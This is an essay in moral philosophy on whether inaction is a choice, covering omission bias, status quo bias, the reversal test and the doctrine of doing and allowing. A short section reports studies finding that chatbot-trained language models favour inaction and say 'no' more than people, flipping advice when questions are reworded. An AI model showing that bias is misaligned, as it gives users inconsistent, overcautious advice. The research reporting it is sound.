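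Postponing a decision can do far more harm than it seems to. Suppose the screening test from the first version of the drug example will be ready in six months. If the regulator approves the drug, 100 people a year would die without the test and 70 with it, 50 from the disease and 20 from the drug. If she withholds the drug until the test is ready, 500 people will die from the disease in the meantime, instead of 50 from the drug. The test then saves 30 lives a year, so it takes 15 years to make up for the 450 lives lost by waiting. The regulator could avoid this loss by approving the drug now and adding the test when it arrives.

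Even a flat refusal can be part of many courses of action. The regulator could refuse the drug and pay for research into a safer one, refuse it but let dying patients have it, or refuse it and do nothing more. The bottom row of the table would have different numbers in each case. "Doing nothing" about a technology is just as vague until someone specifies what people would do instead.

### Whether governments can do nothing

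Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* that governments can't avoid acting, because they always have some policy for regulating what people do to each other. For example, a court that rules against a homeowner suing a factory over its smoke gives the factory a right to pollute. They left open whether the difference between acts and omissions matters for individuals.

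Sunstein and Vermeule applied this to murder. They imagined a government with two packages of policies. Package A includes prison sentences, life without parole and programmes to stop prisoners reoffending, and Package B adds the death penalty. A leading study at the time had estimated that each execution prevents about 18 murders. If that is right, a government that keeps Package A has about 18 more murders for every execution it doesn't carry out, or about 17 more deaths overall. Sunstein and Vermeule thought the government couldn't excuse itself by calling this an omission, even if it had only left old laws in place. They concluded that capital punishment might be morally required.

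They asked readers to assume that each execution deters 18 murders, but warned that this was an average and that further executions might deter fewer. One of them was inclined to be sceptical of the death penalty. They also said their argument was not only for consequentialists, because many deontologists allow exceptions to a ban on killing when enough lives are at stake, and saving 18 lives for each execution might be enough.

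Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, replied that governments do have special duties, but that these don't make a murder the state failed to deter morally equivalent to an execution. An execution is a deliberate killing and, if unjustified, a distinctive kind of injustice. Steiker added that accepting Sunstein and Vermeule's argument would commit us to other brutal punishments. Suppose a Package C included public torture, and each torture deterred more murders than an execution does. It is hard to see how someone could use the argument to support Package B but not Package C.

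The legal scholar Youngjae Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, agrees with Sunstein and Vermeule that governments can't help acting, and thinks Steiker does too. But he says Sunstein and Vermeule attacked the wrong distinction. Deontologists care about the difference between doing harm and allowing it, and people can allow harm by acting. Many philosophers would say that a doctor who switches off a life-support machine lets the patient die.

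Lee also tests the argument on speed limits. Congress repealed the national limit in 1995, and one study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. If a government kills everyone another policy would have saved, then Congress killed these people, and it may have a duty to impose an absurdly low limit. This is a good objection to calling the deaths killings, but Congress plainly did make a choice, and it ought to be able to explain why faster journeys were worth the deaths.

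The evidence on deterrence soon proved unreliable. Steiker called the studies "highly suspect" and cited an article in the same issue by the economists John Donohue and Justin Wolfers, who showed that small changes to the statistical models could make the deterrent effect disappear or reverse. They also noted that murder rates in Canada had risen and fallen along with those in the United States for decades, although Canada hadn't executed anyone since 1962. In 2008 Sunstein and Wolfers wrote in the *Washington Post* that the data did not establish a deterrent effect. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the research couldn't show whether capital punishment raises, lowers or has no effect on the murder rate, and advised against using the research to make policy. This removes the reason for thinking that Package B saves lives, but a government that keeps Package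 A has still chosen it.

### How people judge inaction

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked a small group of people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but sometimes kills. The subjects marked the vaccine death rates, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who wanted only the best chance of survival for their child would accept any rate up to 9. On average, subjects accepted rates up to about 5.5 for their own child, and up to about 5.8 for a law requiring vaccination. So an average subject would reject a vaccine that kills 7 in 10,000, although 3 more children in every 10,000 would die without it.

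In another version the vaccine was harmless but didn't always work, so vaccinated children could still die from the flu. Subjects accepted about 7.1 deaths in 10,000 for their own child. The child's chance of dying was the same in both versions, but people accepted fewer deaths when the vaccine caused them.

They tolerated still less risk, about 4.4 on average, when they learned that 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to the vaccine's side effects and that no test could identify them. The overall risk hadn't changed. Ritov and Baron suggest that people who notice a gap in their information want to fill it before they act, even when that is impossible.

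Rawls's objection to weighing one person's loss against another's gain doesn't apply when deciding whether to vaccinate one's own child, because the same child faces both risks and is safer with the vaccine. The subjects' reluctance to vaccinate therefore looks like a mistake.

In experiments published in 1991, Spranca, Minsk and Baron tested whether people judge harmful acts more severely than harmful inaction. In one story, John, a club tennis player, is about to face the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house salad dressing contains some. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while Lendl orders it. He hopes in both endings that Lendl will get ill. Ten of 33 readers thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet.

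Some people in these studies argued that an omission isn't a cause, because the harm would also have happened if they had been absent or hadn't known about it. Ritov and Baron answer that they were present and did know. That seems right for John, who was at the table, knew about the pepper and could have spoken.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans. Each participant read only one ending of the tennis story and one ending of a story about a witness to a car accident, so nobody could compare the act with the omission. Readers still rated harmful acts as more immoral than harmful omissions (by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations) and assigned more responsibility for them (by 0.40 to 0.53). They also thought the people who acted had intended the harm more. That may partly explain the ratings, since in ordinary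 life an act often reveals a stronger intention than an omission.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis by Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues, combined 21 samples from 13 articles on omission bias, the preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action. The overall effect was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. It was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Some signs suggested that researchers had left studies with weaker results unpublished, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

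Omission bias doesn't appear in every study. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb objected that choosing a maximum death rate requires complicated trade-offs, so they asked people to rate how serious various symptoms were instead. According to *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* (2020), 60 percent of their participants rated the symptoms as equally serious whether they came from the disease or the vaccine, and only 8 percent rated the side effects as worse. But someone can think two fevers are equally bad and still feel worse about causing one of them, so these ratings don't rule out omission bias in decisions. Ritov and Baron say that most people in their own and Spranca's studies showed no bias, but they worried that the minority who did was large enough to influence policy.

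#### Inaction and the status quo

People who refuse to vaccinate might dislike acting, or they might prefer things to stay as they are. An unjustified preference for the way things are is called *status quo bias*. Inaction usually keeps things as they are, so the two biases are hard to separate.

*Status-quo and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) separates the two biases with stories in which people have to act to prevent a change. Frank's investment manager offers to switch his shares to another company unless he objects. Frank doesn't object, and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had. Henry gets a similar offer, objects, and loses the same amount by keeping his old shares. Subjects tended to think that Henry would feel worse, even though he had kept things as they were.

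In a second experiment, 50 people made the same choices several times with different options as the status quo or as the result of doing nothing. When changing which option required action led someone to choose differently, 72 percent of the conflicting choices favoured inaction. When changing which option was the status quo led someone to choose differently, only 51 percent favoured the status quo, about what chance would produce. But in the versions where people had to act whatever they chose, 62 percent favoured the status quo, so some of that preference remained. Ritov and Baron suggest that the fairest arrangement is to require a decision either way. For instance, an official might have to sign a form to withhold a drug as well as to approve one.

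#### Language models

Many people now ask language models for moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

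404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports how people and LLMs answered questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job you hate that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant taking action. The LLMs also chose it about half the time when it meant taking action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

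The training that turns a language model into a chatbot probably caused both biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version without that training didn't.

Cheung and colleagues tested models that are now old. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of dilemmas, though most of them were also small or old. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. In one version, the friend will do so only if you ask, and in the other, he will do so unless you stop him. A model that answers "no" to acting in both versions leaves the deer to suffer in the first and has it killed in the second, so it has no consistent preference about what happens to the deer.

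The rate of such answers ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for a small version of Gemma 3. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. But Gemini also recommended acting in both versions of 23 percent of the dilemmas, which is just as inconsistent. Because inaction always corresponded to the answer "no", these figures could reflect either a preference for inaction or the tendency to say no that Cheung and colleagues found. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements.

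Lee, Song and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced it on average, but asking the model to imagine the same dilemma with the default reversed made it worse.

### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had already proposed a similar exercise for people. Their 2006 paper *The Reversal Test* describes a way to check whether someone who opposes a change has status quo bias.

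Suppose a road has a speed limit of 60 kilometres an hour, and a resident says that lowering it to 50 would do more harm than good. To apply the test, we ask her about raising it to 70. If she welcomes that, she prefers higher limits. If she says that raising it would also do more harm than good, she is claiming that 60 is better than both 50 and 70.

She may have a good explanation. Perhaps engineers tried several limits last year and found that 60 worked best. But if the council chose 60 in 1955, for the cars and traffic of the time, it would be quite a coincidence if that were still the best limit. Bostrom and Ord argue that if she can't explain why neither raising nor lowering the limit would improve it, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

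They were mainly interested in people who oppose using medicine to make everyone more intelligent, but who would also be horrified if everyone became less so. For such people they devised a *double reversal test*, which adds a story:

1. A poison gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It will cause everyone mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise people's intelligence by just enough to make up for this. Presumably they should take it.
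2. Many years later the poison is about to disappear. As people recover from the damage, the therapy will leave them more intelligent than they were before the accident. Should they prevent this, perhaps by putting poison back in the water? Presumably not.
3. By leaving the water alone, people reach the same level of intelligence as if they had taken the therapy without any accident. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case, unless someone can find a relevant difference, for taking the therapy even if nobody ever poisons the water.

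#### Reasons to keep things as they are

One relevant difference is the cost of making the change. British and French drivers can each oppose switching sides of the road without thinking their own side is better. When Sweden switched in 1967, it had to replace road signs, rebuild junctions and buy new buses. But people pay most of these costs only once, while the benefits of a change may last for decades. Someone who opposes a change because of these costs should therefore have some idea how long it would take to pay for itself.

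Another difference is unknown risk. Bostrom and Ord's therapy is safe, but people offered a real therapy might not be sure of that. By the second step of the story, they have lived with it for years and know whether it is safe.

Suppose the damaged, normal and raised levels of intelligence are worth 0, 10 and 18 points, and the risk of the therapy is as bad as losing 9. After the accident, people should take the therapy, because it prevents a loss of 10. Without the accident, they should refuse it, because it brings a gain of only 8. Once the poison is about to disappear, they should not add more to the water, because they have already taken the therapy's risk and would only lose 8 points. These three answers are consistent, so someone can oppose the therapy in ordinary times without being biased.

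But this works only if the risk is between 8 and 10 points. If it were lower, people should take the therapy even without an accident, and if it were higher, they should refuse it even after one. The closer the gain and the loss are in size, the narrower this range becomes, and the harder it is to explain why the risk would fall within it. Bostrom and Ord's test is useful because an opponent of the change has to say roughly how large the risk is.

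The last step of the test has its own problem, because leaving the water alone is inaction, while adding poison to it is an act that harms people. Ritov and Baron's experiments showed that people often favour inaction even when it leads to change. Someone might also refuse to add the poison because they object to poisoning people, not because they think everyone should be more intelligent.

Settled expectations are another reason to keep things as they are. People buy houses, train for jobs and start families assuming that certain things won't change, and they lose something when those things change, even if the new arrangement would have been better from the start. The philosopher G. A. Cohen went further, arguing that we have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists even when we could replace it with something slightly more valuable. If he was right, some preference for the status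 quo is not a bias, as Jacob Nebel argued in 2015.

People form expectations around bad arrangements as well as good ones, so those expectations can't justify keeping every arrangement. Oil companies and car makers had built their plans around leaded petrol, but that was at most a reason to give them time to adjust.

All of these replies give reasons for leaving things as they are, and premise 2 entitles us to ask for such reasons. A regulator who withholds the drug owes the 1,000 patients an explanation. "I didn't do anything" is not a good one, but "I would have had to cause 100 deaths" may be better if causing a death is harder to justify than allowing one.

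## Whether causing harm is worse than allowing it

The *doctrine of doing and allowing* is the claim that causing a harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. If it is true, a regulator can admit that withholding the drug is a choice and still give each of the 1,000 deaths she would allow less weight than each of the 100 she would cause. The experiments on omission bias showed that some people judge roughly this way, but did not show whether they are right to do so.

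Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, defends the doctrine that causing harm is worse than allowing it with two cases. In the first, Bob has a poisonous snakebite and will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who can't get out of its way. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. Most people think he may drive on. In the second, the boulder is standing in the road and blocks Bob's only route. He could push it aside, but it would roll down the slope and kill Victor. Most people think he mustn't, although in both cases only one of them can survive.

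In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, Woollard argues that if causing harm were no worse than allowing it, morality would be either far more permissive than we suppose, letting us kill people to protect our own projects, or far more demanding, making us sacrifice constantly to save strangers. Philippa Foot began the modern debate with *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She wrote that there is surely something wrong with us for letting people in poor countries starve, but that it would be nonsense to say that only the law distinguishes this from sending them poisoned food.

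### Allowing harm and doing nothing

People can do harm, rather than just allow it, by failing to act. Foot's example is an actor who fails to turn up for a performance. Although he only stayed at home, he has spoiled the play, and it would be odd to say that he merely let it go wrong.

People can also allow harm by acting, as a doctor who switches off a life-support machine arguably does. In a case that Woollard takes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a man needs an expensive operation to avoid disfigurement and grabs a rich stranger's wallet to pay for it. If the stranger chases him and gets the wallet back, the stranger has only allowed the disfigurement. Most of the experiments on omission bias compared acting with not acting, so they test the doctrine only in cases where causing harm involves acting and allowing it involves not acting.

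The distinction between doing and allowing harm also differs from the distinction between intending and foreseeing it. Someone can let a child drown in order to inherit his money, and a careless driver can kill a pedestrian without intending to. Foot proposed the doctrine of doing and allowing as a replacement for double effect, using a case where the two give different answers. A hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. Double effect would permit this, because his death would be a side effect that does nothing to save the five, and saving five lives is a serious reason. Foot thought it would still be wrong to make the gas, but that the hospital could let one patient die if the dose he needed of a scarce drug would save five others. She explained the difference by arguing that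 our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them.

The regulator should find this worrying, because her drug passed the test of double effect for much the same reasons as the gas does.

### Two cousins in a bathtub

The best-known attack on the doctrine that causing harm is worse than allowing it comes from the philosopher James Rachels. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), he argued against a medical rule that let doctors stop treating a dying patient but not give a lethal injection. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit a fortune if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith sneaks into the bathroom and drowns the boy in his bath. Jones sneaks in planning to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push him under if he has to.

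In Rachels's example, Smith kills his young cousin and Jones lets his die. Rachels thought neither man behaved better than the other. If Jones pleaded that he had only let the child die, nobody would accept this as a defence. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. He argued that killings usually seem worse because killers usually have worse motives.

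Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, replied that Smith and Jones broke different duties. Smith broke the duty not to interfere with people, and Jones broke the duty to help a child in danger. Both duties applied and neither man had an excuse, so both behaved terribly. In other cases, only one of the duties may apply. Bob's own need to reach the hospital cancels his duty to help Victor, but not his duty not to interfere with him.

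The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects several other replies. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the doctrine, objected that Rachels assumes moral factors simply add up, so that a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases can't make a difference in any. But factors may interact. By Rachels's reasoning, someone who tried salt only in tea would conclude that salt never improves anything. Kagan also pointed out that in another matched pair, killing seems much worse than letting die. The same reasoning would then prove the opposite of Rachels's conclusion.

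Warren Quinn thought Rachels had tested the wrong thing. The doctrine is about how much justification an act needs, so an unjustified killing can be just as bad as an unjustified failure to rescue. Quinn compared this to privacy. The police need less justification than your neighbours do to enter your home without permission, but if the police break in with no justification at all, that is, if anything, worse than a neighbour doing it. Smith and Jones had no justification, so comparing them doesn't test the doctrine. Bob has a good justification, since his life is at stake, and in his case most people do see a difference between causing harm and allowing it.

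Frances Kamm denies even that Smith and Jones are morally equivalent. She thinks that if killing the man responsible would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. This judgement is much less secure than the one about Bob, and readers who remember that Jones was ready to push the boy's head back under may well be willing to sacrifice him too.

Quinn's reply seems the strongest. It explains why the bathtub cases look alike, and it implies that we should look for cases in which people have good reasons for what they do.

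#### The tram and the wording

One such case seems at first to support Rachels. Foot had imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer it away from five people towards one. The driver will kill somebody either way, so under the doctrine he should kill as few as possible. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who would kill one person by turning the tram but would only let five die by leaving it. Most people say the bystander may turn it, although Thomson later changed her mind. If they are right, killing one can be better than letting five die.

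According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm responds by imagining five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the bystander could toss a coin to decide whether to turn the tram. But it seems clear that she must leave the switch alone. So turning the tram towards people needs a justification, even if saving a net four lives provides one in the original case.

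All of this evidence consists of our intuitions about cases, and wording can change them. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for dealing with a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the plans were described as "200 people will be saved" and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent preferred the certain plan. When the same plans were described as "400 people will die" and a one-in-three chance that nobody would, only 22 percent did. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that we mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. Perhaps killing seems worse than letting die only because we see being killed as a loss and not being rescued as a missed gain.

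Kamm answers the claim that the distinction between causing and allowing harm is only a framing effect with a case in which everyone faces a loss. Poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill anyone without protection. You are driving five healthy people to get the antidote, and one healthy person is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to run him over. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how far framing distorts our judgement in less clear cases.

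It is harder to dismiss the finding by Fiery Cushman and colleagues that people's moral opinion of a behaviour affects whether they classify it as doing harm or allowing it. The doctrine of doing and allowing therefore faces the same danger of circular reasoning that Knobe's chairman case raised for double effect.

Another reason to want a definition, which Bennett (1983) gives in *Positive and Negative Relevance*, is that pairs of examples prove little on either side without one. Insincere promises are wrong, yet one torturer doesn't seem noticeably worse than another just because he has also made one. Similarly, Smith and Jones may differ by an amount too small to notice beside so much wickedness. Bennett concedes this even though he thinks the doctrine is false.

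### What makes it doing

Three cases from Bennett's *Morality and Consequences* (1980) help to compare the definitions. In each, a vehicle is on a slope above a cliff, and we add a passenger asleep inside. In the first, John pushes the vehicle and starts it rolling. In the second, the vehicle is already rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and John kicks the rock away. In the third, the vehicle is already rolling and John could put a rock in its path, but he doesn't.

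#### Harmful sequences

Foot starts from the idea that we can pick out a sequence of events leading to a harm, as a coroner does when giving a cause of death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her mature view, a person can stand in four relations to the sequence:

- *initiating* it, by setting it going;
- *sustaining* it, by keeping it going when it would have stopped;
- *enabling* it, by removing something that would have stopped it;
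- *forbearing to prevent* it, by not stepping in to stop it.

Initiating and sustaining count as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing count as allowing it. So John does harm by pushing the vehicle, but only allows it by kicking away the rock.

That last verdict is uncomfortable and shows a gap in the definition. By kicking the rock away, John keeps the vehicle rolling when it would have stopped, which sounds just like sustaining. Quinn found another problem in the case of a man who usually lights his elderly neighbour's furnace. One cold day he rushes off to save some friends, and she freezes. He has let her die, though no harmful sequence was under way when he left. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* answers that the order of events doesn't matter so long as the sequence is independent of what the man does. But Foot never explains what independence means, and it can't mean that he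 has no influence on the result, since he could have saved her.

#### The most direct contribution

Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. He tells the two apart by the person's most direct contribution to the harm. If you go jogging while someone drowns, your jogging explains the death only because it explains why you weren't pulling him out. Your most direct contribution is the failure to rescue him, which is an inaction, so you allowed the death. John's kick is an action, so he did harm.

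Quinn makes an exception for objects whose movement serves our purposes. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to rescue drowning people, when you see someone tied to the track. You could stop the train but choose not to, because you want it to take you to the rescue. Quinn says you kill this person. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded if somebody else had stopped it, you would only have let the person die. This exception could matter for automated systems that keep working towards their owner's goal unless somebody stops them.

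Quinn says little about what an action is, which is a problem for his account. Bennett asked why failing to help shouldn't count as an action too. Most of us can tell actions from failures to act in easy cases without a definition, but people tend to appeal to the doctrine in hard ones.

#### Counting the alternatives

Bennett wanted a definition that doesn't rely on moral opinions or on which words English happens to have, so he considers all the ways a person could have moved at the time. The person's relation to a harm is *positive* if only a small part of those movements would have led to it, and *negative* if almost all of them would have. Only a few of John's possible movements would dislodge the rock, so kicking it away is positive. Almost none would put the other rock in the vehicle's path, so leaving it alone is negative.

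Bennett thinks the distinction in this form obviously has no moral importance. If I caused a disaster, I can't be less to blame just because most of the other things I could have done would also have led to it. He explains the doctrine's appeal by other differences that usually accompany the distinction. Avoiding one particular movement is normally easier than making one, so harm that we do tends to be easier to avoid. We also tend to know less about the harm we could prevent. In Bennett's example, a woman dies in a fire. Anyone in the world with a telephone could have saved her by ringing her at midnight, but none of us knew that she needed waking.

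In the standard objection, Henry is in a sealed room full of metallic dust. If he stays perfectly still, the dust will settle, close an electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Almost any movement would prevent this, so on Bennett's count Henry's stillness is positive, like pushing the vehicle. Quinn reversed the case by giving the bomb a motion detector, so that almost any movement kills Bill. If Henry waves an arm and sets off the bomb, his relation to the death is negative on Bennett's count. That count doesn't support Quinn's judgement that Henry could stay still in the dust if he had to do so to save five other people, but could not set off the motion detector to save them.

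Bennett replied that people can do harm by keeping still. If you are sitting on someone's chest and she will suffocate unless you move, staying put looks like killing her. He is right about that case, but his reply doesn't resolve the motion detector case, where his distinction puts setting off a bomb in the same category as failing to rescue someone. Bennett probably defined a real distinction that has no moral importance and isn't the one the doctrine is about. He himself wrote that his examples confirmed his view so easily that he wondered whether other people had the same distinction in mind.

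Tests based on what would have happened without the agent are also weak when someone else would have caused the same harm, since a torturer has still done the torturing even if a colleague would otherwise have done it.

#### Imposing on someone

Woollard repairs Foot's account by distinguishing the events in a harmful sequence from the background conditions that let it happen. The boulder rolling down the hill is part of the sequence that kills Victor, while the absence of a wall in its way is a background condition. People do harm if their behaviour is part of the sequence, and allow it if their behaviour only affects the background conditions.

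Woollard adds an exception for barriers that belong to the victim. Suppose a parked car is about to stop the boulder, and Bob drives it away to get to hospital. If the car is Bob's, he has only allowed the harm, because he has stopped protecting Victor with something of his own. If it is Victor's, Bob has done harm, because he has taken away Victor's protection. On her view, then, whether John did harm or allowed it when he kicked away the rock depends on who owned the rock.

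| Account | John pushes the vehicle | John kicks the rock away | John leaves the other rock alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Does harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| Quinn | Does harm | Does harm | Allows harm |
| Bennett | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Woollard | Does harm | Does harm if the rock is the passenger's, allows it if the rock is John's | Allows harm |

### Whose body it is

In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn defends the doctrine that causing harm is worse than allowing it by arguing that without it our bodies wouldn't really be ours. Suppose we were allowed to kill a man whenever others stood to gain more than he stood to lose. His life would depend on that comparison, and his wishes would count only as one of the losses weighed. He would never have any real say over what happened to him, so his body would in effect belong to the community.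 Quinn thinks something is a person's own only if that person's say over it can override the greater needs of others.

Frances Howard-Snyder replied that Quinn's argument doesn't show what is special about a right not to be harmed. We could instead divide rights into those that concern the upper half of the body and those that concern the lower half, and always give priority to one set. This would be silly, but it would also let a person's say sometimes outweigh other people's needs.

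Woollard tries to fill the gap with the idea of *imposition*. If Bob pushes the boulder onto Victor, he intrudes on Victor's body. If morality required Bob to stop the boulder with his car and die, Victor's needs would intrude on Bob's body and car. For our bodies to belong to us, we need protection from both kinds of intrusion, so others may not harm us and we need not always save them. We don't need protection from everything that might go wrong. If you stand beside me with a spare umbrella and let me get soaked, you are being mean, but you haven't infringed my authority over my body.

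This answers Howard-Snyder quite well, since a special rule for the upper half of the body would leave the lower half available to anyone who needed it. But a consequentialist could accept that bodies don't belong to people so strongly, or say that people have all the control they need if the law protects them because this has good results. So Woollard's argument mainly shows what else we would have to give up if we rejected the doctrine.

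Woollard doesn't think the protection is absolute. My car is still mine even if I have to use it to drive a stranger with a heart attack to hospital. But she doesn't say how many lives are enough to override someone's protection against being killed. Even McMahan, who did much to refine the distinction, found it hard to believe that how we act on one occasion could matter more than all the extra life lost if we let two people die instead of killing one (McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*).

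### Removing a safety net

In McMahan's best-known case, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net underneath. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, he kills the jumper. But if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, McMahan says the firefighter merely lets the jumper die, although each removes the same net. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* explains that McMahan counts removing a barrier as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs further work from that person or hasn't yet started to protect anyone.

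The enemy's malice might be distorting our judgement, so Woollard uses the same motive in both cases. A man moves a net that is protecting someone in order to save his wife, who is about to fall from another building. Woollard thinks he may take the net if it is his own, but not if it belongs to the person it is protecting.

Many technologies are like this net. Suppose a company's servers adjust the insulin pumps of 10,000 people with diabetes, and the company wants to close the service. On McMahan's account, closing it would be allowing harm, because the company provided the help and has to keep working to provide it. But if the pumps work on their own and the company sends a signal that disables them, it does harm. A government that orders a working service to close didn't provide the help, so McMahan's rule counts it as doing harm, like the jumper's enemy, however good its reasons.

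Woollard is more lenient towards providers. She considers a village that has lived for over a year on the interest from a stranger's bank account. She says that as long as the money is his, he allows harm rather than causing it if he takes the money away. The company could likewise argue that it only allows harm when it withdraws servers it owns.

But if the company persuaded people to throw away their old pumps, it made them depend on its service, and closing that service would complete a harm the company itself set up. Woollard also grants in her survey that many people would call it murder if someone pulled away his own safety net just to protect its expensive frame from the heat. She suggests that the difference between acting and not acting matters morally too, separately from the difference between doing and allowing harm. If so, withdrawing a technology that people rely on is harder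 to justify than never having supplied it, even when both count as allowing harm.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland instead treat the removal of barriers as a separate category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that we must sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. For the company, this would mean keeping the service open at some loss while its customers find another, but not indefinitely.

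### The poisoner who can still warn

Sometimes a person has already done something that will cause harm but can still prevent it. In a case from the recent literature, a woman put poison in a teapot this morning, and a man will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she will have killed him by poisoning the tea, not by staying silent, but her silence will have allowed her to become a killer.

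The philosopher Nathan Hanna used variations of this case to show that her silence is neither ordinary doing nor ordinary allowing. Suppose she can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. If silence were just allowing harm, she should save the five, but it seems that she has to warn him. Now suppose five people are about to drink from the teapot, and she can reach them in time only by driving over someone lying unconscious on a mountain road. If silence were as bad as killing, she should kill one to avoid killing five, but it seems that she must not.

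Ingmar Persson doubts that anyone can justify this middle position. Defenders of the doctrine would have to explain why what we are doing now matters so much, and why we should care more about our own past wrongs than about everybody else's. He thinks the second concern looks like moral self-indulgence. But the poisoner has a simpler reason to put her victim first. It is her fault that he is in danger, so she owes him something she doesn't owe the swimmers.

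A technology company can easily be in her position. Suppose it sold a heater last year and now learns that a faulty valve will kill one customer this winter. It could pay for a recall, or spend the same money on saving five strangers from an unrelated danger. If Hanna's judgement carries over, the recall comes first. The company can't excuse itself by saying it is no longer doing anything, but it also may not put other people in mortal danger to carry out the recall. If it is still making the heaters, its position is simpler, because it is causing harm now and should stop.

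Unlike the poisoner, the company may not have known what it was doing. If no test could have revealed the fault, its special duty to its customers looks weaker. It would probably still have to warn them, but it is less obvious that it should let five people die to do so. Charlotte Unruh argues that cases like these are common in decisions that affect future generations. Her example is whether to limit the climate change that will result from carbon dioxide we have already emitted.

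### What the doctrine implies for the drug

How the doctrine applies to the drug depends on who the 100 are. If they live beside the factory and its fumes kill them, the drug is like Foot's gas on a larger scale. People may sometimes turn a tram towards one person to save five, but that permission doesn't extend to making the drug, because the fumes are a new threat. Foot explained the tram case by saying that we may divert a flood to where fewer people will drown, but may not start a flood to put out a fire.

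But Foot never claimed that saving enough people couldn't justify this. Suppose a defender of the doctrine permits a new threat only if it saves at least k people for each person it kills. The gas saves five people and kills one, so forbidding it requires a k above 5. The drug saves ten people for each one it kills, so a defender whose k is 7 would forbid the gas and approve the drug, and one whose k is 20 would forbid both. The arguments of Foot, Quinn and Woollard don't determine which value of k is right.

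Now suppose that the 100 are patients. The disease affects 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 will die without the drug, and nobody can tell which. If all 10,000 take it, none die of the disease, but the drug kills 100 who would have recovered. Each patient's risk of death falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. If the patients know this and choose to take the drug, they are exercising the control over their own bodies that Quinn wanted to protect, so the doctrine gives little reason to withhold it.

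The accounts also disagree about how to classify the regulator's signing. It is an action, so on Quinn's account she would seem to do harm. Foot might say that she only removes an obstacle, and so enables what the manufacturer and doctors do. Woollard sets aside harm that comes about wholly through someone else's independent choice. Bennett would count signing as positive and not signing as negative, but would tell the regulator to ignore the difference and compare 100 deaths with 1,000. All the accounts agree, however, that the manufacturer whose fumes drift into people's homes does harm.

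Withholding the drug isn't clearly a case of allowing harm either. If the company wants to sell it, patients want to take it, and inspectors seize the shipments, the state is blocking help that someone else is offering. A regulator has a better case for saying she would merely be letting people die when nobody has made the drug yet.

A defender of the doctrine can accept most of premise 2, including that the regulator has to answer for not signing. Rachels pointed out that we can insult a man by not shaking his hand, and a defender can agree. Anscombe, a critic of consequentialism, went further in *Who is Wronged?*, her reply to Foot. She thought that a doctor who gives a whole supply of medicine to one patient wrongs none of the five it could have saved, since none of them can say that the doctor owed it to him. But if the doctor leaves it unused, all of them can complain.

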